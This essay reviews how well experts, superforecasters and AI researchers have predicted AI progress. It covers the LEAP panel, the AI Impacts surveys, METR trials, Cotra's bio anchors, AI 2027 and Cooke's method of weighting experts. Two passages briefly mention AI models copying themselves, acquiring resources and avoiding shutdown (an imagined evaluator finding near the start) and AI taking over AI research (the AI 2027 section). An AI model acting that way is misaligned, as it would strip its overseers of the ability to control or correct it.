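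The 22 participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together. The best one they found was expected to close only about one percentage point of a gap of roughly 25. One possible event was an independent evaluator finding that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said this would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance of happening.

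The two sides were much closer over a longer period. The worried group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Such outcomes included extinction and the loss of half the population together with a large fall in people's well-being. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was therefore about timing.

### A panel that forecasts every month

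The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in 2025. It includes more than 300 computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from the AI industry, along with 60 superforecasters and a large sample of the public. They answer new questions each month, and the institute plans to score their answers as the outcomes become known.

The differences between professions have been surprisingly small. In the first three rounds, 32 of 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups (8%) showed a statistically significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 5%. People in the AI industry were no more bullish than economists. The superforecasters' answers were indistinguishable from the experts' on 69% of questions, and on the rest the superforecasters usually expected less progress.

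One of the larger disagreements between the two groups may help show whether the experts know more or are just more optimistic. The median expert expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. If the true figure is near 8%, the experts will have made the same kind of mistake as the climate specialists.

Several forecasts have already proved too cautious, or nearly so. In late 2025 the panel predicted AI's scores on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

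The experts' five-year forecast failed within weeks, but they underestimated GPT-5.2 by only three problems. The test had 15 problems, so each one was worth almost seven percentage points, and the forecast of 14% meant about two. GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one, and between them they had solved three different problems.

The panel's forecasts about mathematics were also too low. Only 23% of the experts thought that AI would saturate FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems, by the end of 2030. In September 2026 its creators at Epoch AI declared its hardest tier saturated, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

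The third case is closer. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, rates software tasks by how long a human expert would need, and measures the longest task a model can complete. In spring 2026 the longest task at which a model succeeded 80% of the time was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, already above the public's forecast and about 20 minutes below the experts'.

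These examples probably make the panel look worse than it is. A forecast of a rising score can turn out too low years before its deadline, but it can't be shown to be too high until the deadline passes, so the first errors to appear will nearly all be underestimates. The institute also picked striking cases for its summaries, so they don't show how the panel did on the whole list. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), counts the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

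By 2026, superforecasters were no longer consistently more cautious than experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that would happen, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

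The superforecasters also changed their minds more. In 2025 and again nine months later, panelists predicted AI's effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. Tetlock likewise found larger revisions among his foxes, but nobody will know until 2040 whether the panelists revised in the right direction.

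### A dispute about one question

The panel's most quoted result came from a question with a serious problem. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then predicted what share of the panel would choose each one at that time as the best match for what had happened.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI could do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists who expected AI to stall had no scenario that matched their view, and the label "slow" might have influenced the other panelists.

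One of LEAP's researchers replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. He added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. His reply addresses the missing option but not the influence of the label. Measuring that influence would require giving some panelists a different set of scenarios.

The second objection was about arithmetic. The institute had reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the experts had predicted a share of votes, not a probability. Suppose one panelist gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 5% to choose it if it doesn't, so she predicts a share of

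0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5% = 22%.

Another panelist is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 22% of the panel to call it rapid. Both panelists would answer 22%, although the first thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance and the second thinks it has none. In December 2025, after titotal had also made this argument, the institute changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

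The correction doesn't affect the forecasts of benchmark scores or the answers to the later question about AGI, where respondents gave a probability directly. But the institute specializes in forecasting, and outsiders still needed several weeks to get the mistake corrected. Readers of less careful surveys should probably check exactly what the respondents answered.

### What AI does to work and growth

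Forecasts of AI's impact have been tested less often, and in one of the clearest tests two kinds of specialist forecast poorly. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR studied 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

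Before the results were known, economists predicted that AI would cut the time programmers took on a task by 39%, machine-learning specialists predicted 38%, and the programmers themselves predicted 24%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the programmers were allowed to use AI.

After the trial, the programmers still mistakenly estimated that AI had saved them 20% of their time. They had used the tools on their own work for months, but without a comparison they never got the feedback that would have corrected them. The machine-learning specialists knew how the models worked and the economists knew how to study productivity, but neither kind of knowledge brought them closer to the answer. The trial didn't include superforecasters, so it can't show whether they would have done better.

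METR's attempt to repeat the study made the result less clear. METR estimated in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that programmers from the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with a range from 38% faster to 9% slower. For newly recruited programmers the estimate was 4% faster, with a range from 15% faster to 9% slower. By then many programmers didn't want to work without AI and held back the tasks they most wanted to use it for, so the experiment may have missed the largest gains. METR thought AI probably did speed programmers up by 2026, but that its data were poor evidence of how much.

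The specialists may therefore have been early, but their forecast for the trial was about particular programmers using the tools of early 2025, and it was wrong about the direction of the effect.

The outcomes of forecasts for the whole economy are not yet known. Ezra Karger and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to 69 economists, 52 specialists from the AI industry and AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. *How fast is AI going to develop?*, a post in an investment newsletter, reports that all the groups gave broadly similar probabilities to slow, moderate and rapid progress, though the superforecasters leaned towards slow progress and the AI specialists and the public leaned somewhat more towards rapid progress.

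The participants also predicted economic growth in each scenario. Every group expected slow progress to add essentially nothing. They expected moderate progress to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year and rapid progress to add much more, but only the people from the AI industry expected growth above 4% a year under rapid progress.

The newsletter suspects that the industry's higher forecasts are partly self-interested. They could also reflect a better idea of what very capable AI could do. But all the forecasters had to assume rapid progress, which removes much of the advantage of knowing the technology. Forecasters still had to predict how quickly firms would reorganize, what they would invest and which shortages would hold them back, and economists have more relevant training on those subjects. Only one of the three scenarios can come true, so nobody will be able to score the forecasts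 for the other two.

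## AI researchers' surveys and public predictions checked against events

AI researchers made public predictions long before anyone organized panels to collect them. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away, though Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. Neither machine was built by the predicted date. Simon and Allen Newell made a narrower prediction in 1958, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 29 years after their deadline.

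Simon and Minsky were leading experts on AI, but two people's mistakes are weak evidence about a whole profession. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years away. The experts' dates were much like non-experts', which suggested that knowing about AI didn't help people forecast it.

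The comparison contained a mistake. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys described below, noticed in 2016 that the public version of the data didn't identify which people were experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column on how people arrived at their predictions instead, and they agreed that this was an error. When Grace's group, AI Impacts, sorted the predictions by occupation, researchers working on general AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. The corrected data still can't show who was more accurate, because that depends on when human-level AI arrives.

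### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times. It writes to everyone it can find who recently published at certain leading venues, so it hears from many people who would never make a public prediction. The table shows the date by which the researchers as a group gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than people.

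| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates for the first three surveys come from Grace and colleagues. AI Impacts didn't publish the 2024 results until September 2026. A Hungarian news article about the results, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reports that 2,052 people replied to 19,874 invitations, and that AI Impacts then removed the respondents it had invited by mistake.

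These dates are the years in which the researchers' average probability reached 50%. Each researcher gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's answers, then averaged the curves. People often call the resulting dates medians, but they aren't the middle respondent's answers. If three people gave probabilities of 90%, 40% and 20% for 2047, the average would be 50%, although two of the three thought the machines would probably come later.

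The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT launched between the last two surveys. AI Impacts also invited authors from six venues instead of two in 2023, but Grace and colleagues found that the new respondents held similar opinions to the old ones. Most researchers seem to have been as surprised as the public, because their dates should have moved before the launch if they had known from their own work how good language models were about to become.

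### What happened to the milestones

The 2016 survey also asked about 32 specific milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school history essay. Alexander graded the answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*, and judged the researchers too pessimistic about six milestones and too optimistic about six others. The median forecast for the history essay was 2023, which Alexander thought was right. Only one milestone fell outside the researchers' 90% range. AI had not yet beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, which the researchers had been 90% sure would happen by 2023.

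AI Impacts repeated the questions in the summer of 2022, and the new answers were much less accurate. The AI Pluribus had beaten leading professionals at poker in 2019, the year the 2016 respondents had predicted, but the 2022 respondents said that AI would not be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. They also expected AI to sort unfamiliar images into groups and write simple sorting programs in 2025, although Alexander dates both achievements to 2021.

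The respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something that had already happened, and so interpreted the question as asking about something harder. Alexander checked this using five more milestones that, according to his judges, ChatGPT reached when it came out about three months after the survey. The explanation can't apply to these, because they hadn't happened when the researchers answered, yet the median answers still put them between four and ten years away.

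Alexander suspects that many respondents were choosing a number of years from the present that sounded reasonable. He calls this Platt's law, after Charles Platt, who observed that forecasts always seem to put human-level AI about thirty years away. Someone who thinks a task is moderately hard might say "six years" whenever anyone asks. If AI first managed the task in 2022, that answer would have been right in 2016 but wrong in 2022. Between the two surveys, the median predicted date moved three years later. It would not have moved if researchers had kept to fixed dates, and it would have moved six years if they had kept giving the same number of years.

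The dates support his suspicion. In 2016, 15 of the 32 median answers were exactly ten years away. In 2022, 16 were exactly five years away and six were exactly ten. The respondents had different specialities, and the tasks ranged from running a 5-kilometre race to working out the physical laws of a virtual world, so it is unlikely that so many of them were really the same distance away.

The researchers were also poor at predicting the order of events. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to master tasks and the order in which it did. They again expected AI to master Angry Birds first, but in 2023 it still hadn't beaten the best players. Most respondents had probably never thought about the game before being asked.

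The worst misses since then have been in mathematics. The 2016 respondents didn't expect AI to prove theorems worth publishing in a top journal until 2066, and the 2022 respondents said 2037. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that the 2023 respondents thought AI would need 27 years to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. A year later, the forecast was about 2054. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Mathematicians may need years to check the prize solution, but if even a few of the other results hold up, the 2016 date for publishable theorems was about forty years too late.

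### How the wording changes the answer

AI researchers have always predicted that machines will be able to do every task decades before they can do every occupation. The gap between the two dates was 75 years in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. But an occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the answers differed. AI Impacts assigned the two questions at random, so the groups should have held similar opinions. But the people asked about occupations first had to predict when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a hard case, such as a surgeon, may have made full automation seem further off. Also, only the question about tasks told people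 to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

AI Impacts also varied the form of the question. It asked half the respondents for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and the other half for the chance by certain fixed years. The two forms should give the same curve, but in the 2023 survey, answers to the first implied a 50% chance of AI being able to do every task by 2040, and answers to the second implied 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

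Grace and colleagues tried a third approach, in which researchers estimated what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area had covered since they entered it. At that rate, the remaining progress would take a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for every task and far below the 93 years for every occupation. The agreement between the two shorter estimates is mildly reassuring, though the third approach assumes that the remaining progress will be no harder than past progress.

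Wording matters even more for very small probabilities. In an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, the public's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was 600,000 times lower when given as "1 in X" than as a percentage. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the median was 5% as a percentage but 1 in 15 million as "1 in X", which *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* calculates as a 750,000-fold difference. The institute had given the chance of death by lightning as 1 in 300,000, so the lower answer rated human extinction as fifty times less likely than death by lightning.

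The experiment changed both the examples and the answer format, so it can't show which change had the effect. Neither answer clearly reflects what respondents really believed, since people tend to give whole numbers when filling in a percentage box and very small numbers after seeing a list of freak accidents.

AI researchers may be less easily swayed by the percentage format than the public. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% would type 0 or 1 into a percentage box, rather than 5, the median answer in 2023. It adds that researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI gave numbers similar to or slightly higher than those from researchers who had thought little. If the format were misleading people, one would expect those who had thought more to notice and give lower numbers. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing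 in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect on the public and expected a weaker one among experts and superforecasters. These are sensible guesses, but testing them would require repeating the experiment on AI researchers.

One survey suggests that AI researchers, like other people, can give inconsistent probabilities. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and asked others for the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control AI. The second outcome is part of the first, so it can't be more likely, but the median answer was 10% for the second and 5% for the first.

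### Hinton and Brooks

Survey results can hide a good forecaster among poor ones, so predictions by named researchers are worth checking too. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said at a 2016 conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

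The ten years Hinton allowed have now passed. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) reports that American hospitals offered a record number of training places for diagnostic radiologists in 2025. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Hinton made a capability forecast and drew an impact forecast from it. The capability forecast was too early but not foolish, because programs had become good at finding particular diseases on particular kinds of scan. The impact forecast also depended on what else radiologists do, who is liable for a missed tumour, and whether cheaper scans lead doctors to order more of them. Hinton had no special knowledge of these things, and a hospital that took his advice would have been short of radiologists.

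Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once ran MIT's AI laboratory, became known as a forecaster for expecting less progress than his colleagues did. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he has graded them every New Year since. Very few forecasters have let their predictions be checked for so long, and he plans to continue until 2050.

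In 2018 several companies were promising self-driving cars within two or three years, and Brooks correctly predicted that they would take much longer. But he also predicted that no driverless taxi service would take passengers between arbitrary points, even within a limited part of a major American city, before 2032. On an ordinary reading he was wrong by eight years, because Waymo opened such a service to the general public in San Francisco in 2024. A strict judge might keep the question open, since Brooks has emphasized that people still help these cars remotely when they get stuck.

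Many of Brooks's predictions have the form "no earlier than" a certain year. This makes them easy to check, but a forecaster who always chooses a distant year will be right most of the time, because most inventions don't appear in any given year. Brooks also grades his own predictions, which makes the results less reliable. He expected AI's next big thing after deep learning to arrive between 2023 and 2027, and he counted ChatGPT as fulfilling this prediction even though it is an example of deep learning.

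### A model that was right about most of its parts

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report was the best-known attempt to forecast human-level AI with a model instead of a guess. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI, mostly by comparison with the human brain, and how fast the computation available to AI companies was growing. Her forecast was the date when companies would have enough computation to train it, and her median estimate was the early 2050s.

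*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, checks the parts of the model against data up to 2025. Cotra predicted well how much companies would spend and how fast the price of computing would fall, which in 2020 meant foreseeing the enormous data centres of the following years. Her largest error was about algorithms, the methods that determine how much an AI learns from a given amount of computing. She expected their efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but it improved by about 200%. At the higher rate, algorithms become ten times as efficient in about two years instead of almost nine.

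Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on that number than on any other main component. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra suspected that progress on such a narrow test would overstate progress in general, so she lowered the figure. Later research found that the test understated general progress, because researchers had already made most of the easy improvements to the old program, but many remained for the newest systems.

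A subject expert's correction moved a reasonable figure in the wrong direction, and an outsider who extended the published trend would have been closer. But the outsider would also have needed to know which trend mattered, and in 2020 Cotra understood that better than most people.

Astral Codex Ten may go too far in calling a date in the 2050s no longer plausible, since the median expert on LEAP still said 2050 in 2026, assuming that AGI comes this century. Cotra herself had moved her date to 2040 by 2022. It is too early to check that date against events, though her inputs can already be checked.

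### AI 2027

Alexander also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 with the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others. It describes, month by month, how AI might take over AI research during 2027 and soon surpass people at everything. Many readers thought its timeline was absurdly fast.

According to Todd, events by late 2026 had moved 70–90% as quickly as in the scenario. If that pace continued, an event the scenario placed in April 2027, 24 months after publication, would happen between the summer of 2027 and early 2028. Revenue grew faster than in the scenario, where the largest AI company earned $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

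Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, and it deserves credit for being specific enough to check. But its authors presented it as the single most likely course of events, and their median dates were later, so "70–90% as quickly" doesn't measure how well they did on average. The predictions whose dates have passed are also the less surprising ones, and a scenario can be right about two years of steady improvement but wrong about the sudden acceleration it predicts for the third.

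### Todd's comparison

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of progress up to October 2026. His own record was one of them. In March 2025 he had argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and in August he joined LEAP and began giving formal forecasts on its questions. These are the main results:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
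| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

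Todd's 32% and 23% were higher than most people's answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's figure for LiveCodeBench Pro was 33%, not 53%, but either is above the forecast. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. When they said something would happen in six months, he writes, it usually took between six and 18 months.

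He gives two reasons for his errors, both about extending trends. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he didn't know whether that would last, so he chose numbers halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly a score that keeps doubling will rise. Someone who sees a benchmark score go from 2% to 4% may expect another two-point gain when the score is 10%, taking it to 12%, but if the score is doubling, it will reach 20%.

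The comparison is useful, but it isn't properly scored. Todd mostly sets a central forecast beside the latest figure, which shows the direction of an error but doesn't account for stated uncertainty. By his own account, three of his five forecasts fell within the ranges he had given. He also chose which results to present. Nearly all of them depend on how fast language models improved, so, as in the XPT, they provide less evidence than five independent tests would. Several deadlines haven't arrived yet, so his forecast of $225 billion for total AI revenue in 2026 may still turn out too high.

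Todd is generous to the company leaders. If someone predicts that an event will take six months and it takes 18, the forecast was off by a factor of three. For a six-month forecast, the 30% rule that Fye and colleagues applied to past technology forecasts would allow an error of less than two months. Todd's description also covers only events that eventually happened.

### Believers with something to sell

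Sceptics often reply that AI researchers' forecasts are unreliable because they chose the field out of belief in it and many of them own shares in AI companies. Sarma and colleagues list this bias among the weaknesses of expert surveys, which may over-represent people who are optimistic about what AI can do.

AI Impacts has fairly good evidence against one form of selection bias, in which people worried about extinction are more likely to fill in its surveys. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts offered $50 for taking part. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the last page, so few can have quit in protest at the questions. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. The strongest evidence is that respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave a median of 5% for extinction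 or a similar disaster, the same as the median for all respondents.

Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, and they expected human-level AI earlier and gave higher probabilities of disaster. A perfectly representative group of respondents might therefore have been more alarmed.

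AI Impacts can show that its respondents resemble other AI researchers, but that doesn't address the larger complaint that the whole profession consists of people who thought AI was worth a career. Most of those who decided in 2010 that neural networks were a dead end now work on something else. The surveys also miss many of the people with the most at stake. Portfolio notes that the 2024 survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey.

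Recent errors in forecasting AI capabilities have mostly been predictions of slower progress than occurred, in the 2022 survey, the XPT, LEAP and Todd's comparison. If belief and self-interest badly distorted researchers' forecasts, they would be expected to predict progress too early, as Simon and Hinton did. Company leaders, who have the strongest financial interest, were the only group Todd found to be too fast, as a sceptic would predict. But their forecasts were more accurate than those of the superforecasters, who had no AI products to sell. Someone who ignored everyone with an interest in AI would have had less accurate expectations for the last few years.

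Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews survey participants' forecasts for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The larger errors were underestimates. Participants predicted 60% on a test of ordinary computer tasks, where the result was 72.6%, and their forecast for a test of hacking was 20 points too low. Their errors were small overall because they were well informed about recent progress and were forecasting only a short time ahead.

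Underestimating how soon AI would reach benchmarks also doesn't show that a researcher is unbiased about danger. Self-interest could push her estimate of extinction risk either way, since a high number makes her work sound important and a low one discourages governments from restricting it. The 2024 respondents didn't collectively favor faster or slower development. Asked what speed of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster than the current speed, 34% chose slower and 29% chose no change.

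The commentator Richard Hanania thinks people in the AI industry need a separate record of correct predictions to support their claim that AI will transform the world. They say that others should trust their predictions because they have been right so often, and he agrees that they were right about how fast AI would improve. To him, that accuracy makes it more puzzling that the expected economic growth and job losses haven't appeared.

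The question is fair, though the industry has at least a partial answer. AI's effects may lag its capabilities by years, as happened with earlier inventions, and most forecasts of a transformed economy are for 2030 or later. Todd, one of the more bullish forecasters, had written that most of the economy would probably continue much as normal for a while, and he thinks it has. That forecast was correct, but someone who knew nothing about AI would have made the same one.

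## How much a track record should count

Hanania's request for a separate record on economic effects is reasonable, but it doesn't settle how much a record should count. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who spent much of his career at Delft University of Technology, has worked on this question since the 1980s. In his "classical model", experts take a test in their own subject before anyone uses their opinions, and those who do badly can end up with no influence.

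### How Cooke's method works

In the method Colson and Cooke (2018) explain in *Expert Elicitation*, analysts ask each expert two kinds of question. The target questions are the ones the analysts want answered, such as how toxic a new substance is to people. The calibration questions come from the same field, but the analysts know the answers, or soon will, and the experts don't. For each question the expert gives a middle estimate, which she thinks is as likely to be too high as too low, and a range that she is 90% sure contains the true value.

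The analysts then give her two scores. The first, statistical accuracy, measures how easily bad luck could explain her errors. If she is well calibrated, one true value in ten should fall outside her ranges on average. In a test of ten questions, three or more will do so 7% of the time, four or more 1% of the time, and five or more only 0.2% of the time, so an expert with five misses is almost certainly overconfident. (The full score also checks whether the true values fall evenly above and below her middle estimates.)

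The second score, information, rewards narrow ranges. An expert who says that between 3% and 90% of a population has been exposed to a hazard will probably be right, but she hasn't told anyone much. A range of 5% to 10% is far more useful if it is correct.

The analysts multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight relative to the others. Experts below a cutoff for accuracy get no weight, and the analysts choose the cutoff that makes the combined forecast do best on the test.

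One study asked nine experts how much damage invasive species arriving by ship had done in the US Great Lakes. The 13 calibration questions covered things like the weight of fish that commercial boats landed in 2006, which the government hadn't yet published. These are the results for four of the nine:

| Expert | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.454 | 0.27 | 0.124 | 65% |
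| 2 | 0.097 | 0.70 | 0.068 | 35% |
| 5 | 0.0007 | 1.13 | 0.0008 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.000000002 | 2.86 | 0.000000005 | 0 |

Expert 9 gave the narrowest ranges and had by far the worst accuracy. Information scores are higher for narrower ranges, but they can't make up for poor accuracy, because they usually differ by a factor of about three within a panel, while accuracy scores can differ by a factor of thousands or millions. The forecast that gave weight only to experts 2 and 6 had an accuracy score of 0.93, compared with 0.04 for a forecast that counted all nine equally.

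All nine had good professional qualifications. In 33 studies that used the method between 2006 and 2015, only 87 of 320 experts scored above 0.05 for accuracy, and about a third scored below 0.0001. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of each other matched their years of experience and publications, but not their performance on the test.

### Do the weights work on new questions?

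The two Great Lakes experts got their weights by doing well on the test, so their combined forecast unsurprisingly did well on it too. A fairer check would use the target questions, but analysts ask experts those questions because they can't observe the answers. Only two of the 45 studies up to 2006 ever got observations for their target questions, and none of the 33 later studies did.

Researchers therefore hold back some of the calibration questions. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) set the weights using 80% of the questions and tested them on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*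 (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

They did better because their ranges were narrower, although they were also less accurate. On the questions held back, the average accuracy score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Cooke and colleagues consider this loss of accuracy small given how much more informative the forecasts are, and they are probably right about estimates of fish catches. The trade-off is less attractive for disasters, because a narrower range may leave out the outcome people are worried about. Holding back 20% of ten questions also leaves only two, which is too few to expose most overconfident forecasts.

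Robert Clemen had raised the problem of new questions in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008). He removed one calibration question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. In *Response to discussants* (2008), Cooke instead split each of 13 studies' questions in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons.

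Cooke also argued that Clemen's check was biased, because removing a question raises the weight of whoever got it wrong. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of heads, another says 20%, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails. The experts did equally well, so their combined forecast is 50%. But if someone removes one of the tails, the first expert seems four times as credible as the second, and the combined forecast for the missing toss becomes 68% heads. Removing one of the heads makes it 68% tails, so the combined forecast always leans away from the actual result. The objection seems right, though Cooke's 26 comparisons are weaker evidence than they look, because each study supplied two of them using the same experts.

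Clemen also asked whether the method gives experts a reason to be honest about each separate answer. Cooke replied that scoring answers separately has a different aim, and gave the example of two weather forecasters who each predict rain on 1,000 days. The first is perfectly calibrated. The second gives the same probabilities just as often, but it always rains when she says 55% or more and never when she says 45% or less. She is badly calibrated, yet she has the better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17. Cooke regards this as a reason not to rely on such scores. But anyone who looked at the second forecaster's record could tell from her forecasts exactly when it would rain, so a method that gives her almost no weight discards the better forecaster.

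In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, Bolger and Rowe (2015) criticized weighting experts by their performance. Cooke (2015), in a reply with the same title, objected that they had not used the extensive public data on how experts perform.

One of the more convincing results is that some experts really are better than others. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel, so that each imaginary expert had a random mixture of the real experts' answers. If the real experts had differed only by luck, the shuffled panels would have had similar differences between their best and worst members. The real differences were much larger, and luck alone would produce differences that large less than once in a million times. So an expert who does well on some of the questions in a study tends to do well on the others, though the questions in a study all concern one subject.

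The method would suit some questions about AI quite well. A panel could take a test on unpublished benchmark results and then forecast next year's. Colson and Cooke give reasons to doubt that it would suit questions about extinction. They say that expert judgement isn't appropriate where a field has no relevant science or measurements, as with questions about the behaviour of a god. They add that nobody may have predictive expertise when an outcome depends heavily on how people behave. They also warn that people will reject the weights if they don't believe the test has much to do with the target question.

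### Can a record expose someone who exaggerates small risks?

Even a test made up of unlikely events might not help, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they imagine two forecasters, F and G, who each answer questions about a different set of events. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that she says 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million.

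F is the better forecaster, but each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better on the logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates tail risks.

These numbers are so large mainly because F and G answer different questions. If G happens to get slightly easier ones, the difference in difficulty will hide F's tiny advantage. When F and G answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, because they give identical answers whenever the true probability is above 1%.

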